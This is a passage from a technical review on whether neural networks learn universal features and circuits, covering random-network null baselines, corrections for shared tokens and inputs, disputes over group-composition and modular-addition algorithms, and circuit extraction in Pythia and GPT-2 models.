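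Heap and colleagues leave open whether their results on language models are explained by structure in the input or by structure that the random weights create. The distinction matters for universality because structure from the input would be the same in two random networks, whereas structure created by the weights would presumably differ between them.

### Single-token latents and richer ones

These scores may mostly reflect how easy a latent is to describe. A latent that is active on a single token is very easy to describe, and a random network can have many of them. Heap and colleagues support this with nine randomly chosen latents from the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9b. For each latent, the strongest examples share one token, such as "trainers", "small" or "Stark". Trained models also have latents like these, but they have richer ones too, which an average score can hide.

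Heap and colleagues measured the difference with token entropy. If *pₜ* is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* ln *pₜ*.

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. The average entropy rose with depth in trained models. It tended to be lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way.

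High entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract feature, because the noise version had high entropy in every layer. The combination of entropy and description score is more informative. In the randomised models, latents active on more tokens generally had worse descriptions, but the trained model had some latents that were active on many tokens and had good descriptions.

The type of input also affects the comparison between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to any rare token that a random network could preserve.

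Reproducibility can also help distinguish a trained model from a random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy. Descriptions of latents could still score highly on the random copy, but the share of latents that reappeared in nearly all other SAEs fell sharply. This is surprising if a random network represents tokens separately. One possible explanation is that these SAEs had only 16,384 latents for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each SAE would have to omit or combine many tokens, and different seeds might do so differently. Training SAEs with more latents than tokens would test this.

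### Random parts inside the autoencoder

The SAE itself can be partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the trained Gemma-2-2B but froze or restricted some of the SAEs' parts. In one version, the decoder directions kept their random starting values. In a second, each decoder direction could move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third, the encoder directions stayed fixed.

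The second version came closest to a fully trained SAE. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained SAE, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did at least as well on a causal editing test, which changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts alone. The version with a completely fixed decoder explained only 58 per cent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with about 0.73 for the fully trained SAE. But when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent, its accuracy was 0.70 with either of these two SAEs.

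Tests of concept recognition imply little about universality, because a latent that passes need not have a counterpart even in another SAE on the same model. Fixed decoders show this. If two SAEs each had 73,728 random decoder directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best cosine between a latent in one and any latent in the other would be only about 0.10. None of their latents would match at the usual threshold of 0.7, but both SAEs could still recognise concepts well.

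Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When the features varied widely in frequency, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly those that occurred most often, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Two models could therefore share all 3,200 features and still appear to share only the most frequent ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

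### A formal test against randomised computation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a hypothesis test. The researcher computes a score *T* for the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on randomised copies, and calculates a p-value from the rank of *T* among their scores, as in the earlier test with shuffled inputs. Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

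The paper applies the test with 100 random copies to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
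| Location of a named place | Pythia-160m | The embeddings alone are much better | The final layers are better |

BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the first result. Words such as "awful" already carry much of the information, and random layers pass on enough of it for a probe to use. BERT's later layers also had a growing advantage over the random networks, although the advantage was not significant.

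In the third test, the random copies kept their trained embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The test therefore measures what the layers add, and anything the embeddings learned counts as part of the baseline.

A researcher could apply the same test to universality by using the match rate between two trained networks as *T*. Each null score would be the match rate between two untrained networks with different seeds, after the same SAE training, search and filtering. The researcher should also report the size of the difference between *T* and the null scores, which a p-value does not measure.

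### What each kind of randomisation preserves

Different random controls keep different parts of the original system, so they don't provide interchangeable null baselines:

| What the researcher randomises | What remains | What a better score for the original suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, at their starting scale | Architecture and token identity | Some effect of training |
| All weights, at their trained scale | The same, plus the scale of each weight matrix | An effect beyond the scale of the weights |
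| All layers, but not the embeddings | The same, plus learned similarities between tokens | Learning in the layers |
| One block of layers | Everything learned elsewhere | Learning in that block |
| The embedding at each occurrence | Trained layers, but no token identity | Dependence on the tokens |
| The axes of a trained layer | All of the layer's information | A special role for individual neurons |
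| Part of the SAE | The whole trained model | Learning in the SAE |

How the weights are randomised can affect the result. Heap and colleagues found that models with weights randomised at their trained scale resembled the trained model more closely than models with starting weights did. They suspect that the size of the weights in each layer controls how activations grow through the network. Lan and colleagues kept the trained embeddings in their randomised control, so its low similarity scores are evidence about the layers above the embeddings.

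### Shared tokens in trained networks

Many of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2 respond to a single token, a letter, the previous token or the position in the text, so part of their agreement could come from the shared input. Tokens can also make chance correlations much higher than the length of the text suggests. Suppose each neuron in two untrained networks has a random activation for every token in the vocabulary, regardless of context. If two tokens drawn at random from the text are identical 1 per cent of the time, the text provides only about 100 independent observations, however long it is. The best of 98,304 candidates would then have a correlation of about

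√(2 ln 98,304 / 100) ≈ 0.48,

instead of the 0.0005 calculated earlier for 100 million independent tokens.

The rotated-basis baseline largely protects against this problem. Random mixtures of such neurons would match about as well as the neurons themselves, so the excess correlation would be close to zero. The single-token neurons that passed the threshold therefore show that training gave the same tokens their own neurons in several networks. Some of these neurons also distinguish a word from the same letters inside a longer word, but the shared response to the input is still fairly simple.

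### Removing token identity from a correlation

A partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are related after removing the influence of a third. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, 100 of which are "bank", and models A and B each have a latent that is active only on "bank". Model A's latent has an activation of 16 when the passage is about money and 4 otherwise. Model B's latent has an activation of 16 near the start of a sentence and 4 otherwise. Each latent has an activation of 16 on half of the 100 occurrences, and the two have the same activation on 62 of them.

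Across the whole text, the latents have a correlation of 0.80. But each also has a correlation of 0.86 with a variable *t* that is 1 on "bank" and 0 elsewhere. The partial correlation is

(*r*_AB − *r*_At*r*_Bt) / √((1 − *r*_At²)(1 − *r*_Bt²)) = (0.797 − 0.733) / (1 − 0.733) ≈ 0.24.

The share of variation in one latent that the other accounts for falls from 64 per cent to 6 per cent. Most of the match came from the token, and the latents' responses to its different uses have little in common.

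A real latent may respond to many tokens. To remove the effect of the current token, a researcher can calculate the latent's average activation on each token and subtract that average wherever the token appears. She should estimate the averages on separate text, because otherwise the activation on a token that occurs only once would equal the average, and subtracting would leave zero. Removing the effect of the previous token as well is much harder, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs.

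The table of averages is also a useful baseline, because it shows how well the token alone predicts a latent. In the example, the table correlates at 0.86 with A's latent, while the supposed counterpart from model B correlates at only 0.80.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) builds such a table into the SAE. The table stores one vector for each token, so the latents represent what the token does not explain. The table consistently improved reconstruction in layers 5 to 11 of GPT-2 small, and the benefit did not visibly fade in the deeper layers. It also helped in the three layers of Pythia-1.4B tested. Matching the latents of two such SAEs would be a natural way to look for agreement beyond token identity.

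However, subtracting a lookup table can remove too much. A latent for French text is active mostly on French words, so a table of averages would predict it well, and subtracting the table would remove much of its match with a French latent in another model. But token numbers don't encode that "chien" and "maison" belong together. The models had to learn this, so the correction would discard part of a learned feature. An untrained network with random embeddings is a better baseline here, because it can tell the two words apart but would group them only by chance.

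Token identity also explains some latents better than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that stable latents, which recur across SAE seeds, are less tied to spelling than unstable ones. Among latents with good descriptions, "substring" appears in 11 per cent of descriptions for stable latents and 39 per cent for unstable ones, while "phrase" appears in 32 per cent and 4 per cent respectively. Surface forms therefore do not fully explain the agreement between SAEs on the same trained model.

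Even for single-token latents, agreement between SAEs varies with the type of token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares 474 pairs of latents for the same tokens in two families of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The number of layers that needed the latent differed by at most two between the families for 93 per cent of code and maths tokens, but for only 29 per cent of function words such as "the". The paper suggests that several latents can share the representation of a frequent word, so the result depends on how each SAE divides that representation among its latents. An average over all tokens would hide this difference and would depend on how much code the sample contained.

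### Removing input similarity from layer scores

Layer scores such as CKA need a different correction because they compare pairs of inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, subtract the similarities that already exist between the inputs. If *K* is a layer's table of similarities and *K*₀ is the same table for the raw inputs, the corrected table is

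*K* − *αK*₀, where *α* = Σ *K*₀ᵢⱼ*Kᵢⱼ* / Σ *K*₀ᵢⱼ².

The number *α* is the regression coefficient that lets the inputs explain as much of the layer's table as possible. The researcher corrects both networks' tables this way, adjusts them so that they stay valid for CKA, and compares what remains.

An example with 20 small photographs shows why this matters. Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained image classifier. They also compared the original classifier with a version that had received further training on a similar task. In the first layer, ordinary CKA ranked the two pairs the wrong way round:

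| Pair of networks | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Original and further-trained network | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The random networks still scored 0.43 after the correction. Part of this could be chance, since the formula given earlier implies that two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 8 would score about 0.42 on 20 inputs. Correcting for shared inputs therefore doesn't replace a test against shuffled inputs.

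In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether 50 networks trained on small photographs resembled a network trained on ImageNet more than random networks resembled each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected either none or 28 per cent of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. The corrected version detected all of them. From the fifth block on, neither version detected more than 4 per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that the two sets of photographs may lead to different high-level features, and that deeper layers may transform input similarities in ways that simple subtraction cannot remove.

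The correction also helped with text. Cui and colleagues further trained a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected it to change least for the languages closest to the English reference. The rank correlation between language similarity and ordinary CKA was −0.36, although they expected a positive one. After the correction it was 0.92, but this is based on only four languages.

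### Changing the tokenizer, the language or the data

A study can also reduce what the networks share. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia and Mamba models with the same tokenizer and training dataset, so the high correlations they found could partly reflect shared tokens. Two models with different tokenizers would still process the same words, but a latent that depends on how one tokenizer splits them would be harder to match. Models trained in different languages would share far fewer words.

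Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose such a design but report no results. They plan to use Goldfish, a collection of models that share an architecture and were trained separately for 350 languages, and to train SAEs on each layer. They would give the models translations of the same sentences, match latents one to one by their activations across sentences, and call a group of matched latents universal if it covers at least 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the languages.

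This design would remove most shared tokens, but not all shared input. Translations have the same meaning and often the same numbers, names and punctuation. Long sentences also tend to have long translations, which could make unrelated latents correlate if the researchers add up activations over each sentence. Zhou and Salhan expect the universal features to include punctuation and numerals, which are the parts of the input most similar across languages.

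Their baselines would not settle this. Shuffling the sentences for one language would remove every effect of shared content, including sentence length. Another proposed baseline shuffles the order of the latents before matching, but the matching step would undo the shuffle and return the original score. Untrained models in each language would be a better control, because they would keep the effects of sentence length, numerals and punctuation while removing everything learned.

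Two models trained on different texts can still produce similar activations because the researcher tests them on the same passages. Models tested on different passages can also agree because their training texts had similar patterns. A study should therefore report whether it varied the training data, the test inputs or both.

### When the data are the finding

Agreement that comes from data isn't always an error. If two models learn to recognise French because both saw French during training, the data caused the agreement, but only through learning. Many universality claims predict this kind of agreement. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis goes further and attributes convergence to the shared world that different kinds of data reflect. Subtracting every effect of the data would therefore remove the learned agreement that these claims describe.

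The right control depends on the claim. To test whether training on ordinary text produces a French feature, researchers can compare trained networks with untrained ones, and they can train models without French to see whether the French text is necessary. Agreement between models trained on the same data is weak evidence that the transformer architecture produces certain features regardless of the data, so testing that claim requires varying the data.

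Agreement between networks can be real even if random layers also produce it. Two untrained networks may both represent the token "papers", and an SAE on either could find it. It would be correct to say that their representations share this feature, but that would be little evidence about what networks learn. The finding would also have little practical use, since anyone can check the text itself for "papers".

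## Comparing circuits between training runs and models

Two networks can represent the same features and still use them differently, so researchers also compare circuits. To do this, they need to know how each network reaches its answers, which is easiest for small mathematical tasks where they can check every possible input. Even on these tasks, research groups studying nearly identical networks have disagreed about which algorithm the networks use.

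### Two explanations of the same networks

One dispute concerns the group composition task described earlier, using the 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to identify *ab*, the permutation that results from applying one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues explained their networks with representations, which assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each permutation so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations. On this account, the network works in three steps:

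1. It looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. It scores each candidate answer *c* by the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c* and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*. In the most closely examined network, the sign and standard representations together accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. The sign representation is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, and the standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. When the part of the activations that carried the product in the standard representation was ablated, the network did worse than guessing.

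Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the simple sign representation, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. They argued that the neurons detect cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up the permutations. For example, the 24 permutations that move object 1 to position 5 form a coset. In their example neuron for this coset, *a* and *b* each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the contributions cancel if and only if *ab* moves object 1 to position 5. If the neuron is active, *ab* is not in the coset, and enough such neurons together rule out every answer but one.

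To test whether each neuron's values were nearly constant within cosets, the researchers divided the sum of its variances within the cosets by its overall variance. They searched all the subgroups that define cosets for the lowest score. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority scored below one in a million. Chance can't explain these scores. A neuron with random values would score about 2 at best, because there are always at least two cosets and each would have roughly the full variance.

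We cannot resolve the dispute from the networks' outputs, because a network could produce the same scores by multiplying matrices or by counting how many cosets *ab* and *c* share. With the standard representation, the score is the trace, which equals the number of objects that *ab* and *c* move to the same position, minus 1, so it is 2 if the two permutations agree on three objects and 4 if they agree on all five.

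The choice of explanation also changes which networks count as the same. Stander and colleagues found that circuits built on the cosets of the same subgroup used different representations in different runs. Under Chughtai and colleagues' explanation, these would count as different circuits, although they behave identically.

### An explanation strict enough to fail

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on the same task and found that both earlier groups of researchers had described real properties of the neurons. They also found that each representation the networks used rearranges a small set of vectors, much as rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors.

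This helps explain why some representations turn up more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learned the standard representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. The standard one needs at least 5 vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. The seed still affects which representations a network learns, but researchers can partly predict which are more likely.

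Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The coset explanation alone guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. The fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but nothing for roughly half. A poor guarantee can result from overly cautious assumptions in the proof, even if the explanation is right. But when the researchers inspected the networks, they found that many of the failures did depart from the explanation, some because neurons for certain pairs of vectors were missing. All 100 networks matched the two earlier descriptions, but only 55 showed neither of the two departures from the stricter one.

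They also questioned the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation. One intervention replaced the networks' activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. If the coset explanation is right, only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, so this change should help, and performance did improve. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the results went in the same direction, so the interventions do not support the claim that the original networks used that algorithm.

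More recent theory describes what these networks tend to learn but does not yet predict individual runs. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how networks learn representations for any finite group. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a bias towards learning lower-dimensional representations first, which is slight when a network combines two elements and stronger for longer sequences. The paper calls this a form of strong universality, though the result concerns the order of learning, not which representations the trained network ends up with. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training.

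Agreement on representations also needs a null baseline. Permutations of five objects have only six representations besides the trivial one. If two networks each picked two of the six at random, they would share at least one 60 per cent of the time and both 7 per cent of the time. The real chance levels are higher because networks often learn the sign and standard representations.

### The clock and the pizza

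Researchers have had a similar dispute about modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms. Both place *a* and *b* on a circle. The clock algorithm adds their angles, as in the rotation procedure described earlier. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint.

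For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/59. The two algorithms score a candidate answer *c* by

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, it is 0.87 for 3 and 5 but 0 for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. A pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

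Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a transformer with uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight, and the clock pattern in a standard transformer. When they isolated single circles in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The two formulas have a squared correlation of 8/π², or about 0.81, so a perfect pizza network would also seem to follow the clock formula quite well. A rival algorithm is therefore a much stricter baseline here than random outputs, since the 75 per cent would look like good evidence for the clock if nobody had tried another formula.

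They then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Their main results cover only networks that place the numbers on circles. Just 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples did this, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for transformers with two to four layers. The clock and pizza algorithms predominated in these circular networks, but the result doesn't show how most successful networks solved the problem.

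### Reuniting the clock and the pizza

Two papers from 2025 argued that the algorithms are more similar than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compared the networks' methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can together identify a number. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to candidates that lie close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single out one answer.

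The number of random frequencies needed for modular addition provably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a 95 per cent chance that the correct answer beats every rival by at least a tenth of the maximum score, six random frequencies are enough modulo 59, and eight are enough modulo 590. The number of frequencies in trained clock networks, pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks followed this logarithmic pattern.

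McCracken and colleagues' description is broad, but some networks do not fit it. In networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, the number of frequencies used was about half the modulus, which would be 29 for addition modulo 59. The researchers found that adding another layer or learned embeddings made networks use far fewer frequencies, but did not know why.

A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), compared groups of first-layer neurons that share a frequency, including neurons from a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them, produced a torus, the surface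 of a doughnut, in four dimensions. The researchers concluded that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm and that the original clock circuit does not arise naturally in training.

This is strong evidence that the first layers are alike, but networks with similar first layers can still differ in later layers. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between *a* and *b*, on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence). The result was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. Anyone who treats the two as one algorithm still has to explain this difference.

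### Fixing the level of description

The studies of modular addition can all be right, because they describe the networks in different amounts of detail:

| What has to be the same | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Final answers | All successful networks agree |
| General method: combine clues from a few frequencies | Clock, pizza and many feed-forward networks agree |
| Shape formed by the inputs to the first-layer neurons | Clock and pizza agree, but one feed-forward design differs |
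| Formula for the output scores | Clock and pizza differ |
| Particular frequencies | Networks differ from seed to seed |

Researchers who choose the level of detail for a comparison after seeing the networks can report either universality or its absence. They should choose it beforehand, based on how they plan to use the result. The output formula matters for predicting which sums a network is most likely to get wrong, because pizza networks have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. But even a shared formula isn't enough to let researchers reuse one network's list of important neurons in another.

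A researcher who claims that two networks share a circuit should name a network that would fail her test. The claim "both networks use internal signals to find the sum" is too broad, because it would also be true of a network that had memorised every answer. Specific matches can occur by chance. If two networks that add modulo 113 each picked five of the 56 possible frequencies at random, they would share at least one frequency 39 per cent of the time.

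### Extracting a circuit from a language model

Researchers cannot check every possible input to a language model, and they usually find circuits by testing which connections matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied an automatic method called ACDC to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC treats a model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each edge carries one node's output to another.

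Their main task was copying. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. In a corrupted version of the prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so the model has no clue to the answer. The extraction then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and on the corrupted one.
2. Choose an edge, and replace what it carries in the normal run with what it carried in the corrupted run.
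3. Measure how much this changes the model's predictions.
4. If the change is below a threshold, remove the edge from the circuit. Otherwise, keep it.
5. Repeat for the other edges.

The remaining edges are the circuit. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold in the study changed the size of the circuits by a factor of about two to three.

Earlier comparisons of language models mostly looked at whole components. Makou and colleagues describe a study by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who tracked circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters at points across 300 billion tokens of training. One of the tasks was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm stayed stable while the components that carried it out changed. This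 supports universality of the algorithm but not of its implementation. Makou and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether the changes in components affected how the circuits worked.

The level of detail matters in language models too. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in it, even connections that the search removed. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits could therefore both seem to work because the test restored connections that neither contained.

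### Different circuits in one model

Makou and colleagues tested whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. They extracted circuits using words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four, with three separate samples of words for each. This gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total. Each model's 15 circuits came from the same trained network, so the study shows how much circuits can differ within one model, but does not compare models with each other.

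The overlap in the table is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column gives the overlap we would expect between two random sets of edges of the average size:

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
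| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

Changing the frequency of the words reduced the overlap by only 0.013 to 0.032. Most of the disagreement also appeared when the researchers repeated the search on new words from the same frequency band. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the same task and band had an overlap of 0.385, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 56 per cent of their edges.

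The different circuits also had much the same effect. Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to a core of edges found in all five conditions. On average, the added edges helped 81 per cent as much on the other conditions as on their own in Pythia-70m, and 97 per cent as much in Pythia-1.4b. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The researchers call the apparent difference between circuits "phantom specialization".

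Their test can detect real differences. They trained six small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The test then found that the circuits differed in both structure and function. But for the copying task in Pythia, it could have missed very small effects or differences between features inside a single component.

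The core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, kept 71.4 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 13.7 per cent in Pythia-1.4b. Edges found in most of the conditions were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters, so the smaller figure does not necessarily mean that larger models share less of their computation between common and rare words. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions is very strict when the search is noisy. If each search had an independent 80 per cent chance of finding a useful edge, all five would find it only 33 per cent of the time, while at least three would find it 94 per cent of the time.

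### Why random edges are a weak null

Each of the 75 circuits performed better than 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because most small sets of edges do nothing useful, and the random sets did not have to be connected. If copying required one particular chain of three edges, a random 2.8 per cent of the edges would contain the whole chain about once in 46,000 attempts. A real model may have several chains that can do the copying, but a random set will still usually lack at least one edge from each.

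The accuracies in such a comparison are easier to interpret than their ratio, which can make the result look more impressive than it is. If a circuit keeps 20 per cent of the model's accuracy and random edges keep 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 200. If random edges keep only 0.01 per cent, the ratio rises to 2,000, although the circuit hasn't improved.

A better null would keep the properties that any working circuit needs. Researchers could draw random sets of edges that connect the input to the output and match the real circuit's number of edges in each layer and of each type. A harder test would use edges that matter to the model for other reasons. For example, researchers could take the circuit for subject–verb agreement, adjust it to the size of the copying circuit and test it on copying. If it did nearly as well, most of the copying circuit's success would come from general-purpose connections.

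Another baseline is to choose edges by their individual importance and ignore how they work together. Makou and colleagues tried something close to this when they compared extraction methods. In the models above 160 million parameters, a method that ranks edges separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. Outperforming edges that each seemed important is stronger evidence for the ACDC circuits than outperforming random edges.

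None of these nulls accounts for the search that found the circuit. ACDC chooses edges because they preserve the model's predictions, so the null should include a search too, for example by running the same extraction on a model with randomised weights, as in the tests described earlier. Comparing two models also requires matching their attention heads, and the null should repeat that matching, as it should for latents.

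### One network, several valid circuits

Before comparing circuits, researchers should check that each one explains its own model. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with only the circuit intact, and necessary if the model fails without it. Makou and colleagues cite work by Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024), who used statistical tests, and other studies as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both properties. Two circuits that are incomplete in different ways will differ even if their models work identically.

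The copying circuits passed a strong test of necessity. Removing their edges reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six. Removing the same number of other edges with similar individual effects would show how unusual this result is.

A model can contain more than one circuit that passes every test. Suppose a model has heads A, B and C, and a task requires C together with either A or B. A search that tries removing A first can do so, because B does the same job, but it must then keep B, while a search that starts with B will keep A. The resulting circuits, B with C and A with C, are both sufficient for the task but share only C.

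Makou and colleagues describe a study by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that examined this problem exhaustively in tiny networks trained on logical functions. A single network could have several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the same causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew greatly with network size. The copying circuits in Pythia suggest that the problem also affects language models.

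The proper baseline for comparing circuits between models is the variation among repeated extractions from the same model, just as retraining an SAE on the same model gives the baseline for comparing latents. Suppose repeated extractions from model A share 56 per cent of their edges, and so do repeated extractions from model B. If circuits from A and B share 50 per cent after the heads are matched, most of the disagreement comes from the extraction. If they share 10 per cent, the models probably differ, provided the heads were matched reliably. With only one circuit from each model, a researcher can't tell these cases apart.

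### Counting the heads that carry an answer

Researchers can avoid the arbitrary choices of a step-by-step search by testing every possible set of components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in seed. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. For each subset, they replaced the heads' activations on one prompt with those from the other and recorded how often the model's answer changed accordingly. They defined the size of the circuit as the number of heads in the smallest subset whose success rate exceeded a chosen threshold.

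GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the other five models needed two. The researchers also checked every head on its own and every pair among all 144 heads. No pair was enough in GPT-2 small, and exactly one pair was enough in each of the other models. A network can therefore have a single smallest circuit under a precise definition, even though a looser definition would allow many. The five models agree only coarsely, because equal size does not show that the pairs do the same job.

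The result also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 95 per cent, some of the models that differed only in seed needed two heads and others needed three. A drop in the success rate from 95.1 to 94.9 per cent can add a head to the circuit even if the heads have hardly changed, so this difference is not necessarily evidence against universality. In one of the language models, the circuit size went from two to three and back again during the second half of training, so the difference between seeds was no larger than the variation within a single training run.

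Cases near the threshold also take the most interventions to settle. He and colleagues proved that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the best subset's success rate and the threshold, so a case half as far from the threshold needs about four times as many. A study that compares circuit sizes should therefore report the success rates and repeat the comparison at several thresholds.

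## Ablation tests and the meaning of a failed match

Interventions can test matches between single latents as well as whole circuits. Two latents can point in nearly the same direction and still do different things in the model, so a researcher can ablate each one and compare how the output changes. If the two SAEs are trained on the same model, every failed match also shows how easily a search can miss something that is there.

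### Ablating a latent and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, by Karl Li, applies this test to DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that represent an image as a list of vectors, mostly one for each small patch. Li trained SAEs with different seeds on one layer of a model and paired their latents one to one by decoder direction. He then tested each pair in three steps:

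1. Subtract the first latent's contribution from every vector in the layer, run the later layers, and record how the output changes.
2. Restore the original activations and do the same with the matching latent from the second SAE.
3. Compare the two changes on 500 images that neither SAE saw in training.

If *δ*₁ is the change from the first ablation and *δ*₂ the change from the second, the error is

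*ε* = Σ‖*δ*₂ − *δ*₁‖² / Σ‖*δ*₁‖²,

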